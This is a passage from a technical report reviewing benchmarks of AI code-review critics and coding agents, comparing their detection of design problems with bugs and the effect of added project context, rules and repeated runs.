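Coding agents can open and search files, so they have a better chance with smells that extend beyond one class. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Python. An AI agent inserted seven kinds of smell into clean code from seven large open-source projects, and the researchers kept the 294 cases where the relevant tests still passed. Other agents then had to remove the smells. Their instructions named the smell and the files involved, and sometimes the classes and methods too.

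The best combination, the agent Qwen Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified the right class or method in 89 percent of cases but scored only 0.50 out of 1 for removing the smell. The language model that did the scoring gave the original clean code 0.97. Agents typically addressed the smell in one place and missed its effects in other files. The 89 percent is a generous measure of detection because the instructions included most of the answer, and an agent could locate the main class without establishing how far the problem extended. A repair can also fail for reasons unrelated to recognition, such as the 20-minute time limit.

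Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead may be partly an artefact. Lin, Hu and colleagues mention that model as an example of one that can insert the smells, and a model may more easily detect faults that it would produce.

### Designs with few smells

A critic could recognise every catalogued code smell and still miss what a design lacks. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) compared student and AI versions of Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. The students wrote theirs in Java for a postgraduate course on software maintainability, some before language models were widely used and some after. GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models produced the AI versions, with 90 attempts per combination of model and prompt.

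The AI programs had fewer smells per thousand lines than the students' programs, and were generally smaller and less tightly coupled. But they left out more of the six concepts that Zhang, Wen and Tempero had drawn from the rules of the game: board, game, player, pit, house and store. A program can, for instance, keep all 14 pits as a plain list of numbers, with no class for a house or a store. It can do this without any overlong code or code that relies too heavily on another class's data, so a critic checking a list of smells could easily approve it. Prompts with more specific design advice generally led the models to represent more of the concepts, though still fewer than the students did.

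Zhang and colleagues regard the missing classes as a sign of oversimplified design, which is reasonable if the game is going to grow. For a game that stays as small as Kalah, the plain list might be better. They compared the structure of the programs but didn't measure how hard each one was to change.

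## Bugs versus design problems in reviews of real changes

In a real review, nobody tells the critic which faults to look for. To learn whether it misses design problems more often than bugs, researchers have to score both in the same test, because tests differ in their labels, models and matching rules. In tests that do this, critics find a smaller share of the design problems that human reviewers raised than of the bugs. The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points. Much of that variation probably comes from differences in what the critics could read and what their instructions asked for.

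### Requested changes in Python projects

Zeng and colleagues built SWR-Bench from 1,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Reviewers had requested changes in half of them. The critic receives each pull request as it stood just before the first human review, so it can't see the reviewers' comments. A language model extracted the requested changes from the discussions, and two people checked each pull request. They dropped any in which reviewers had asked only for changes to wording or layout. The 500 pull requests with requested changes average 1.9 each, and about a third of these changes are functional.

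Another model scores the critic's report by splitting it into separate findings, assigning each a type, and deciding whether any finding raised each requested change. Human and model raters agreed well on whether a finding matched (kappa 0.71 to 0.87). The functional scores count only findings that the scoring model classed as functional, so they could leave out a correctly reported bug that the model misclassified as a maintainability defect. This can't have happened often, because the published figures work out to roughly 230 matches whether one adds up the separate types or counts all findings together.

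PR-Review had the highest F1 of the seven tools. The table gives its average results with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Zeng and colleagues publish precision, recall and the number of comments per pull request, and the two columns of totals are estimates from those figures.

| Type of change | Comments by PR-Review | Changes reviewers requested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
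| Logic | 350 | 110 | 17% | 55% |
| Missing checks | 120 | 40 | 13% | 40% |
| Solution approach | 370 | 245 | 13% | 19% |
| Code organisation | 50 | 100 | 25% | 13% |
| Names and comments | 170 | 205 | 16% | 13% |

Code organisation covers moving or removing code. Solution approach covers implementing something differently, but also requests for tests, so it isn't purely a measure of design.

PR-Review commented on organisation only once in every 20 pull requests. It made about 50 such comments for 100 reviewer requests, so its recall could hardly have exceeded 50 percent even if every comment had been right. But its comments on organisation matched a reviewer's request more often than its comments on logic did. This fits poorly with Zeng and colleagues' preferred explanation that many maintainability requests are matters of taste, because the tool's comments should then seldom have matched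 the reviewers'. Only about a dozen did match, so the precision figure is uncertain, but the tool clearly made too few comments on organisation to cover the requests. Taste better explains the results for solution approach, where PR-Review commented as often as it did on logic but matched far fewer requests.

### Whether missing labels explain the gap

Missing labels can lower a critic's recall only if it reports selectively. PR-Review does, making about 1.5 comments per pull request. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 38 percent of the reviewers' requests in pull requests where they had made only one, but 9 percent where they had made five or more.

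If all 370 comments on solution approach were valid, and the reviewers' requests were a random sample of the valid points, a recall of 19 percent would imply about 1,900 valid design points in the 1,000 pull requests, or roughly two each. Most of them would be unlabelled, since reviewers raised only about one for every four pull requests. An average of two isn't absurd. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), engineers checked both human and model comments on 200 other pull requests and accepted about three per pull request on maintainability or readability.

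Even so, PR-Review would have reported only a fifth of the valid points on solution approach, so an author who relied on it would still miss most of what a reviewer might have said.

PR-Review's brevity doesn't seem to be the main reason it misses maintainability requests, since a tool that comments far more often still missed most of them. With DeepSeek-R1, Hybrid-Review, which adds warnings from static analysis, made about eight comments per pull request, compared with 1.7 for PR-Review. The published figures imply that Hybrid-Review's recall on everything other than functional changes was about 20 percent, compared with 14 percent for PR-Review. This isn't a clean test, because many of the extra comments may just have repeated static-analysis warnings.

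The instructions seem to matter more. The simplest tool in the comparison gives a model the diff and the description with a plain prompt. Averaged over the same three models, it found 25 percent of the functional changes and about 18 percent of the rest. PR-Review uses a longer prompt that instructs the model to sort its report into problems with tests, problems with security, and other improvements. It found 44 percent of the functional changes and about 15 percent of the rest. PR-Review is much better at finding bugs and slightly worse at finding everything else, so its gap is about 29 points, compared with about 7 for the simplest tool.

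A stronger model didn't close the gap between bugs and other problems either. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 raised PR-Review's recall from 41 to 65 percent on functional changes, but only from 15 to about 22 percent on the others.

### When the critic can read the discussion

Detection rates for structural and functional defects are much closer in MCR-Bench. Zheng and colleagues tested seven models on reviews in five programming languages and measured the share of each type of defect that the models found. On average, the models found 39% of organisation defects, 42% of solution approach defects, 50% of logic defects and 56% of missing checks. Weighted by how common each type is, the rates are about 41% for the two structural types (organisation and solution approach) and 48% for all functional types.

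| Model | Functional defects | Structural defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

These figures use the same weights. DeepSeek V3.2 has almost no gap, while Kimi K2 has one of about 15 points.

However, the models in this test can read part of the answer, because their input includes the review discussion up to that point. If a reviewer wrote in the first round that a function belongs in another module and the author hasn't moved it, the function still counts as a defect in the second round, and the model can find it by reading the reviewer's comment. The labels for a round even include defects that the author has just fixed, which a model can hardly find in the latest code but can learn of from the discussion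 or the fix. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the model also sees the comments that first raise a defect in the current round.

A critic that reads the review discussion can repeat a complaint about design as easily as one about a bug, so including the discussion should narrow the gap between their scores. Suppose a critic working alone would find 45 percent of bugs and 15 percent of design problems. If the discussion already describes half of each kind, and the critic repeats 70 percent of those and finds the rest at its usual rates, it will score 57.5 percent on bugs and 42.5 percent on design. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, although the critic's own ability to find either kind has not changed.

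Zheng and colleagues suggest that the easier types may leave clearer cues in the discussion. But most models scored lower in later rounds, when there was more discussion to read, so long threads evidently confuse them as well as help them. In a quarter of the missed defects, a model had dropped an unresolved problem from an earlier round. The two tests also differ in their models, languages and projects, and MCR-Bench counts requests for tests separately. The discussion is a likely reason for the smaller gap, but probably not the only one. Scoring only the defects that were new in each round, with that round's comments hidden, would show how much the discussion contributes.

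The MCR-Bench results also make it doubtful that bugs versus design is the right distinction. The average hit rate was 0.40 for performance problems and 0.41 for faults in how the code uses external systems or libraries, about the same as for design. Similarly, in SWR-Bench, PR-Review found only 19 percent of "larger defects", which are functional problems so extensive that the pull request was never merged. A missing check is often visible in the changed lines, but a reviewer can't always tell from those lines whether code will be slow or whether a library will behave as the author expects. Programmers who examined missed defects for Zheng and colleagues attributed 23 percent of them to dependencies between files or effects elsewhere in the system. Models may find it harder to detect any fault whose evidence lies outside the change, and design problems may be more likely to be of this kind.

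Severity may also account for some of the gap. The models found 52 percent of major defects but only 40 percent of minor ones. The severity scale mostly measures lost functionality, and a badly placed function causes no such loss, so design problems will tend to rank low.

### What the tools comment on

PR-Review almost never commented on organisation, but that could be a quirk of one tool. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) sorted comments from people and four other tools (Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent) by hand into ten categories. Security, efficiency, compatibility and error handling made up about the same share of the tools' comments as of people's. Tests and unusual inputs made up a larger share of the tools' comments, and design, maintainability and documentation made up a much smaller share.

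Two of these categories, "Design" and "Maintainability", cover what this report calls design problems. "Design" means how the code interacts with other parts of the software, such as what a function takes and returns. "Maintainability" includes code smells, complexity, organisation, readability and logging.

The tools also did worst in the areas they commented on least. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues measured this with c-CRAB, a test set built by turning human review comments into automatic tests. They started with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and kept the 595 that made a specific, verifiable point. For 481 of these, a model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed after the author's fix. Finally, they gave a coding agent the human comment and kept the 234 cases in which its revision passed the test. To score a review tool, they give the same agent the tool's comments instead,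 let it revise the code, and run the tests.

Claude Code's comments led to a pass on 32 percent of the tests, Devin's on 25, PR-Agent's on 23 and Codex's on 20. Pass rates were highest where the human comment was about correct behaviour or unusual inputs, low for design and documentation, and between 8 and 27 percent for maintainability. The human score is 100 percent, but only because the researchers discarded every comment that the agent couldn't turn into a passing revision. A second human reviewer would score lower, perhaps much lower on design.

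Zhang, Ruan and colleagues classify the 234 tests by how they check the code. The 192 "structural" tests search the source code for a particular pattern, and the 42 "behavioural" tests run the program. The tools passed 16 to 31 percent of the structural tests and 31 to 38 percent of the behavioural ones. The labels don't distinguish design problems from bugs, so these results don't compare how well the tools handle each.

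One structural test comes from a pull request in PostHog, a product analytics tool. The new code stored a list of column names, each limited to 200 characters. A reviewer warned that users could run out of space and asked for an unlimited text field type, so the test checks for that type's name in the code. The limit is closer to a bug than a design problem, since a long name could make saving fail. Claude Code also noticed the limit but suggested raising it to match a similar field, so the revised code failed the test even though the critic had spotted the problem.

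Tests of this kind are especially likely to reject valid design comments, because a design problem usually has several acceptable fixes. If a critic told the online shop to move `round_to_cent` into a new shared module, and the test searched for a call to the function in its old module, the critic would get no credit for noticing the duplicate. When two of the researchers checked 50 tests against the original comments, they agreed on 84 percent of them, and the doubtful cases included tests tied too closely to one solution.

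The selection of comments, by contrast, could inflate the design scores. A vague remark that code belongs somewhere else is hard to turn into a test, so the design comments that were kept are probably the more specific ones, which should be easier for a critic to match. The low design scores could therefore understate or overstate the tools' ability. The tools also seldom raised design at all, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the tests.

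### Valid comments that no reviewer made

A tool can make useful comments even if it scores low against human comments. Two annotators examined 92 comments by the four tools on six of the c-CRAB pull requests and judged 77 of them useful. A comment counted as useful if it pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement, which is a fairly low bar. Since comparatively few of the tools' comments are about design, most of the 77 were probably about other things.

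Judgements of usefulness also depend heavily on the judge. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated the same comments from a critic based on GPT-5-mini. One rated 98 percent of the comments useful and another 42 percent.

AACR-Bench is a more thorough attempt to find what human reviewers don't mention. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 391 points that reviewers had made on the 200 pull requests, which came from 50 projects in ten languages. Six models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 software engineers checked the results. At least two engineers judged each comment, and a core team settled disagreements. The engineers accepted 1,114 further comments, so the original reviewers had raised about a quarter of the 1,505 points in the final set.

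Of that set, 626 points concern maintainability or readability, but this category is broad and includes small, local problems. One accepted comment is a request to remove an empty `cleanup` function or explain its purpose. Across all types of points in the set, half require only the changed lines and their immediate surroundings, and only 15 percent require other files or the pull request description. A model can therefore make many valid remarks about maintainability without noticing that a class duplicates one in another folder.

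Only about 31 of the 391 points that human reviewers made also came from a model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report much higher recall, up to 47 percent, but all five models they scored had also helped write the labels. GPT-5.2, given only the changed lines, title and description, matched 43 percent of the points that supposedly require wider knowledge of the project. Some of these points may have needed only the description, but GPT-5.2 had probably also contributed some of them. The set is good evidence that human labels are incomplete, but it is weak evidence of how much a model would find on its own.

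### Bugs that reviewers let through

Critics look good at finding bugs partly because these tests mostly use bugs that a human reviewer already noticed. CR-Bench-v2 instead uses bugs that got past review. Pereira and colleagues started from known bugs in open-source Python projects and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. A critic succeeds if one of its comments identifies that bug.

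The two best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of 174 bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8 percent, although the judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful on average. In SWR-Bench, which uses mostly the same projects, PR-Review with GPT-5 found 65 percent of the functional changes that reviewers requested. The two tests use different tools and scoring, but the gap in results suggests that critics are more likely to find the bugs people also find.

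CR-Bench-v2 contains no comparable test for design. The model that selected the cases was instructed to reject refactoring, and the critics were prompted to ignore style. The benchmark's largest category, with 144 of the 174 bugs, is again called "structural", but here the word means errors in a program's logic and sequence of steps.

However, researchers could use the same method to test design warnings retrospectively. Instead of bug fixes, they could trace later restructuring, or the merging of duplicate code, back to the pull requests that introduced the code.

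### Running a critic more than once

A single review can miss much of what a model is able to find. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same model five times on SWR-Bench, it found only 27 requested changes in all five runs. They then had a model merge several reviews into one and discard suggestions that looked wrong. Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised recall from 14 to 30 percent, and the published F1 implies that precision stayed at about 17 percent. Five merged Flash reviews had a slightly higher F1 than one review by Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost about a third less.

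Even ten reviews together found only 30 percent of the requested changes. If each review had an independent 14 percent chance of finding each change, ten reviews would find 78 percent of them. The model therefore misses many of the same changes every time, unless the merging step discards many correct findings.

Asking a model to criticise its own review helps too. In CR-Bench-v2, a second pass to look for missed bugs raised the average detection rate by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model. Different tools also catch different problems. In c-CRAB, at least one of the four tools led to a pass on 97 of the 234 tests, or 41 percent, compared with 32 percent for the best tool alone. In AACR-Bench, 1,027 of the accepted points each came from only one of the six models, while 118 came from two or three.

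Zeng and colleagues don't break the merged scores down by type, so it isn't clear whether merging reviews helps critics find design problems as much as bugs. That depends on why critics miss design problems. If a model would mention a misplaced function in one review out of eight, ten reviews would probably catch it. If the prompt steers the model away from organisation, or the duplicated code is in a file it never opens, repeating the same review will change little. The merging method also matters, because a product that keeps only findings that appear in several reviews will lose those the model seldom mentions, which are likely to include comments on organisation.

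### Scores by test

Scores can't be compared across rows because each test has its own labels and measure. For c-CRAB, the functional column combines the categories for correct behaviour and unusual inputs.

| Test and measure | Critics | Functional score | Design score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWR-Bench: recall, before any human review | PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | 44% overall, 55% for logic | 13% for organisation, 19% for solution approach |
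| MCR-Bench: hit rate, with earlier discussion visible | Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 41% |
| c-CRAB: tests passed after revision | Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent | Highest of the categories | Low for design, 8–27% for maintainability |
| CR-Bench-v2: known bugs found | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, each with a second pass | 13–34% | Not tested |

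## Whether project knowledge closes the gap

A critic can miss a design problem because it had no access to the evidence, because it never opened the file containing it, or because it read the file and didn't notice the problem. Giving the critic access to more of the project fixes only the first of these. In tests so far, project knowledge has helped most when somebody had already turned it into specific rules and given the critic the right one, and much less when the critic had to find the relevant file or discussion itself.

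### What each wider view can reveal

The online shop's discount function gives an idea of what a critic gains by reading more.

| What the critic can read | What it could learn about the discount | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The diff | The function never checks the percentage | Whether the shop already has a rounding routine |
| The whole repository | `round_to_cent` exists, and calling it may create a dependency cycle | Why the team divided the code as it did |
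| Past reviews and discussions | The team once decided to keep rounding in one place, and why | Questions that nobody has discussed |
| Written rules | All rounding belongs in the money module | Decisions that nobody has written down |

In a dependency cycle, two parts of a program each need the other, so nobody can test or reuse either one alone. Suppose the money module already imports the invoice code to look up a customer's currency. If the invoice code then imports the money module to call `round_to_cent`, the two form a cycle. The diff contains only the new import, because the old one is in a file that the pull request doesn't touch.

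Human reviewers sometimes point to code outside the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to check 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories. In 6.5 percent of them, the reviewer named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. For example, one reviewer recommended a function from an untouched file because it was the more common way to do the job. The true share must be higher, because the program detects only exact names and misses remarks like "we already have a helper for this."

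The odds that a comment mentioned code outside the diff rose by about 35 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project (interval 15 to 59 percent). Farrag found a similar pattern for pull requests written by people. A critic that reads only the diff therefore probably misses more in a large project than in a small one.

### More text can make a review worse

Putting more of the project into the prompt is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't reliably help. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models on 350 pull requests. With only the diff, they found 15 to 31 percent of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. When Kumar added the contents of the changed files, the models became much worse at detecting issues that depend on the surrounding code, even though the extra text should have helped with those.

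All eight models did better with a prompt of 2,000 tokens (short chunks of text) that contained the diff and a summary than with one of 2,500 tokens that added several other kinds of context. Kumar suggests that a long prompt spreads a model's attention too thinly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because both prompts are short by current standards. The content of the extra text probably mattered more than its length.

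Carefully selected context seems to help a little. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), a model that had to list every issue scored 3.76 percentage points higher when it also received nearby code and similar changes. A model that had to report only the main issue gained 1.16 points.

Project context doesn't help if it is poorly selected. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in AACR-Bench where a standard text search retrieved code unrelated to the problem. The model then had little more than the diff to work from, and reliably caught only problems such as spelling mistakes and style violations. They expect agents that run their own searches to do better, since an agent can read the change, form a question and then look for the answer.

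### Routines that already exist in another file

Duplication across files is a good test of that expectation, because the repository contains all the evidence. To report the shop's second rounding routine as a duplicate, a critic has to find `round_to_cent` among the other functions and recognise that the two routines do the same job.

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can recognise duplicated functionality in pairs of programs the researchers chose. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than conventional detectors at recognising pairs that do the same thing in different ways. A critic reviewing a new function has to find any match among perhaps 5,000 old ones in the repository. If it compared the new function with each of them and wrongly reported a match 1 percent of the time, it would raise about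 50 false alarms. It therefore has to narrow down the candidates first, for example by searching for "round" or "cent".

None of the researchers discussed here measured how often a critic does the whole job. Böckeler's trial shows that a critic can do it, since the one she tested found nearly identical code in three files. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, because they should look for an existing routine before writing a new one.

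*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 chains of five tasks in five Python libraries. The agents ran on four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each in two agent programs. Each task asked for three new functions, and the reference solution built on existing ones. Some of these existing functions came with the library, and the instructions never named them. The agent had written the others in earlier tasks, and the instructions listed them and encouraged the agent to reuse them.

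Depending on the combination, the agents opened 35 to 61 percent of the library functions that the reference solution used and called 49 to 76 percent of them. An agent can call a function without opening it if it has seen a call elsewhere. Agents were more likely to reuse functions they had opened, so they missed some of the functions because they hadn't looked at them.

But not looking can't explain why the agents sometimes failed to reuse functions they had written earlier. They opened at least 98.9 percent of these functions, yet called only 67 to 86 percent of the ones they should have built on. "Opened" is a generous measure, since reading one line of a function was enough, but the agents also knew from the instructions that the functions existed.

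By the fifth task, about half of the chains contained a copy of existing logic, while the share of tests the agents passed had hardly changed. The real number of copies is probably higher. Ma and colleagues count new code as a copy if it doesn't call the existing function but calls at least 80 percent of the functions the existing one calls. They consider only functions that make at least three such calls. `round_to_cent` calls nothing, so their method would have missed the shop's duplicate.

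They then varied the information one model, Qwen3.7-plus, had about its earlier work. With no notes, it reused 30 percent of its own functions. With a list of their names and descriptions, it reused 68 percent. With their complete source code in the prompt, it reused only 29 percent, and by the last task 95 percent of its chains contained a copy. However, the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions and the source code didn't, so that instruction may explain much of the difference.

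Either explanation suggests that a team could try giving a critic an index of shared routines and telling it to compare every new function with the index. The index would need to be fairly complete, because agents that had one explored less, opening 35 percent of the relevant library functions, compared with 56 percent for agents that had no notes.

A critic might do better than these agents because it can search for an existing routine without also having to finish a task. But a model that doesn't look for an existing routine when writing code might not look for one when reviewing code either. Researchers could test this with little extra work by running critics on the finished chains, where they already know the locations of many copies. The answer is becoming more important. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) measured redundancy in one repository and found that agents, more than human developers,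 add code that repeats existing functions in different words.

### Design trade-offs in the Linux kernel

A repository may contain both rounding routines, but it seldom records why a team preferred one working solution to another. Zhou and colleagues tested whether old discussions from the mailing list for the Linux kernel's memory management code can supply the reasons.

Zhou and colleagues first checked how often design trade-offs arise. A language model extracted 1,774 decisions from 600 discussions between 2021 and August 2026, and three other models labelled them by majority vote. About 60 percent of the discussions involved at least one design trade-off, whereas El Zanaty found design comments in only a third of OpenStack reviews. The difference may be because they counted any choice between plausible alternatives that called for technical reasoning.

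In about 34 percent of the discussions, developers revisited a question from an earlier discussion. The true figure is probably higher, since the models compared each decision with only the eight most similar earlier ones. Even so, many trade-offs probably have no precedent for a critic to look up.

#### The benchmark

Zhou and colleagues built their test set, DesignReviewBench, from 6,542 discussions held between January 2025 and August 2026. They kept a trade-off only if reviewers had considered at least two real alternatives, the final version of the patch differed meaningfully from the first, and the kernel had adopted the final version. Two models and then two people had to accept each case. This left 72 patch series (sets of related patches) with 79 trade-offs.

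These labels are stricter than ordinary review comments, because in every case the discussion ended in a different design. The critic receives the original patches, the kernel's code at the time, and an instruction to look for design trade-offs. Three language models judge each finding, giving 1 for the right trade-off, 0.5 for part of it and 0 for a miss. On a sample of 100 pairs, their average scores had a correlation of 0.945 with those of two people.

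#### How DesignLore uses old decisions

Zhou and colleagues built DesignLore, a system that works in three stages. They give the example of choosing between two ways of erasing a huge page, one faster and the other better at letting other tasks run.

1. **Extracting decisions.** A model reads each e-mail together with the one it answers and picks out every separate suggestion. It then works out whether a suggestion refines an earlier one, competes with it or raises a new question. All the suggestions about one question become a "decision case", which records the problem, the kind of code that raised it, the options with their advantages and conditions, the final choice and the reasons. In an April 2025 discussion, the problem was how much memory to erase in one go. One option was to erase many pages together, which is fast. Another was to erase them in limited batches and let other tasks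 run in between.
2. **Sorting them by code pattern.** The system arranges the cases in a tree of categories according to the kind of code that gave rise to them. The wording of a discussion is a poor guide, because a later patch may raise the same question about a different feature. The huge-page patch concerned memfd, a kind of file that exists only in memory, whereas the April discussion was about another change.
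3. **Planning and checking.** When a new patch arrives, an agent reads it, finds matching categories and retrieves old cases. It writes a plan of possible concerns, then checks each one against the current code and drops those whose conditions no longer hold. For the huge page, it would have to check the page size and the settings that control when one task may interrupt another.

In the test, DesignLore could use only e-mails from 2021 to 2024, so that it couldn't look up what reviewers had said about the patches. This limit also excluded the April 2025 discussion.

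#### Results with one model

In the main comparison, every system ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenCode is the general-purpose agent that DesignLore is built on, and Sashiko is a reviewer that the Linux Foundation developed for the kernel.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 0.087 | 0.274 | 0.132 |
| OpenCode | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| OpenCode with keyword search of old e-mails | 0.155 | 0.226 | 0.184 |
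| OpenCode with the most similar old e-mails | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.211 |
| Codex | 0.173 | 0.272 | 0.211 |
| Sashiko | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| OpenCode with decision cases (stage 1) | 0.159 | 0.217 | 0.184 |
| OpenCode with cases and categories (stages 1 and 2) | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| DesignLore (all three stages) | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 |

DesignLore reached an F1 of 0.259, compared with 0.213 for the best existing system. It found about four more of the 79 trade-offs than Sashiko and about 14 more than plain OpenCode.

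As in other tests, a sound trade-off that no reviewer raised counts as an error, so the precision figures understate how often a finding is valid. The published scores imply that DesignLore made roughly 170 findings, or between two and three per patch series, for 79 labelled trade-offs. Even if it had found all 79, its precision would have been about 0.46 and its F1 about 0.63, but its actual F1 of 0.259 is well below that. It missed more than half of the trade-offs the reviewers raised. Zhou and colleagues didn't have kernel developers take the same test, so it isn't clear how many of the 79 a second expert would have named.

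#### Knowledge or method

The rows for the separate stages suggest that old decisions helped little on their own. Adding the decision cases and the categories raised precision but slightly lowered recall, and F1 rose only from 0.173 to 0.192. Adding planning and checking then raised F1 to 0.259 and nearly doubled recall. About three-quarters of the total F1 gain came with this change in how the agent worked.

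Zhou and colleagues conclude that organising the old discussions matters, not just having access to them. Their own figures give this limited support. Without the planning stage, the system using organised cases scored lower than OpenCode given the eight most similar e-mails. Codex, without any old e-mails, scored as well as that version of OpenCode.

Zhou and colleagues did not test an agent that plans and checks but has no history. If it scored about 0.25, the critics would mainly have lacked a careful procedure. If it scored about 0.19, they would have needed both the procedure and the knowledge. The study removed the stages only in order, starting from the last, so its results fit either possibility.

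#### Other models and agents

| Model | Sashiko: recall | Sashiko: F1 | DesignLore: recall | DesignLore: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.228 | 0.115 | 0.304 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.363 | 0.213 | 0.411 | 0.259 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.357 | 0.218 | 0.409 | 0.271 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.509 | 0.255 | 0.649 | 0.297 |

DesignLore did better than Sashiko with all four models, so its lead is probably not luck. But the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of system. Sashiko, which uses no archive of decisions, had almost the same F1 with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash as DesignLore had with GPT-5.6 Luna, and higher recall. A ceiling of 0.213 for critics without organised history therefore applies only to GPT-5.6 Luna.

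DeepSeek's results may be somewhat inflated, because DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash was also one of the three judges and one of the two models that approved the benchmark's cases. It may have been more likely to accept trade-offs described the way it would describe them. Averaging over three judges reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The gain also differed between agents. DesignLore raised F1 by 50 percent for OpenCode but only 3.9 percent for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5. A score of 0.20, for example, would rise by 3.9 percent to about 0.21, a change too small to distinguish from chance with 79 trade-offs. Claude Code may already plan and check its reviews in a similar way, or Claude Sonnet 5 may have less need for the record of past decisions. Zhou and colleagues changed the agent and the model together, so we can't tell which. An added procedure like DesignLore's could become less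 useful as agents improve, but the reasons for past decisions would still help wherever a model can't work them out from the code.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Processing 8,382 old discussions cost about $325, and each review then cost 5 cents, compared with 3 cents for plain OpenCode and 10 cents for Sashiko. Most teams would have more trouble assembling an archive of such discussions. Kernel developers argue in writing and in public, but many companies settle design questions in meetings, so a system can't extract the reasons unless someone wrote them down.

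### Rules that a program can check

Teams can also state their decisions as rules instead of leaving a critic to recover them from old arguments. The most exact kind of rule concerns dependencies, and conventional software can enforce it. An architecture check works like this:

1. People assign the files to parts of the system, such as screens, business logic and database access.
2. They list which parts may use which.
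3. A program reads the import statements in every file and builds a graph of the actual dependencies.
4. It reports every dependency that the list forbids, and can also report cycles.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) covers tools such as ArchUnit, which runs these rules as automated tests, so a forbidden import can block a merge. The checks need no language model and give the same answer every time.

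The results depend on the quality of the rules, and *ArchGuard-APR* (2026) points out that an incomplete or mistaken list can reject good code. The programs also miss some dependencies. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite a comparison in which ten checkers found an average of 77 percent of the dependencies in test code.

More importantly, many design problems break no dependency rule. The shop's discount function would pass every architecture check because its author repeated the rounding instead of depending on the money module. A strict limit on dependencies could even encourage developers to copy code.

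*ContextCov* (2026) takes rules from instruction files for coding agents and turns the exact ones into conventional program checks. One such rule, from the code editor VS Code, is that general utilities belong in the lowest layer of the codebase. If an agent puts a new function for tidying file paths in a higher layer, next to the code that calls it, a program can detect the mistake. For vaguer rules about what a component should be responsible for, ContextCov uses a language model to judge whether the change follows the rule and issues a warning if it doesn't.

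### Models as judges of written decisions

Models seem to be quite good at that last task when given the right rule. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) used 980 architectural decision records from 109 open-source projects. These records are short documents in which a team states a design decision with its context and consequences. For each decision, a search retrieved the five most relevant pieces of code, and four small open models classified the code as compliant, non-compliant or insufficient to judge.

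In a sample of 305 human-checked decisions, the models' F1 on violations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. The published rates imply that the sample contained 65 violations, and that Qwen3 found 60 of them and raised ten false alarms. That is far better than any critic did on the kernel trade-offs, even though these models, at 8 to 15 billion parameters, were much smaller than the leading ones.

The comparison exaggerates how much a written decision helps. The people who checked the answers saw the models' reasoning, which may have made them agree too readily. Su and colleagues also counted a decision as violated when the retrieved code showed no trace of it. A decision to log every payment, for example, would count as violated if the search failed to retrieve the logging code. The test also removed the hardest part of a real review, recognising that a particular decision applies.

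Written decisions evidently don't give the models everything a reviewer knows. The models did worst at recognising cases that couldn't be judged from the code, with F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.79. Of the 92 decisions that at least one model misjudged, 39 concerned infrastructure and deployment, 24 were broad principles, and 16 depended on how several modules worked together.

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow rules that projects had never written down as rules. They used a model to extract design constraints from pull request discussions in six projects, including the web framework Django. Each constraint consists of a problem, the acceptable solutions and when each solution applies. Their test set, SWE-Shield, links 1,787 constraints to 495 issues for agents to resolve.

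The agents wrote code rather than reviewing it, so this is indirect evidence about critics. Between 33 and 50 percent of their solutions satisfied every constraint that applied, and between 36 and 43 percent violated at least one. No constraint applied to the rest. Solutions that passed the tests were hardly more likely to comply with the constraints than solutions that failed.

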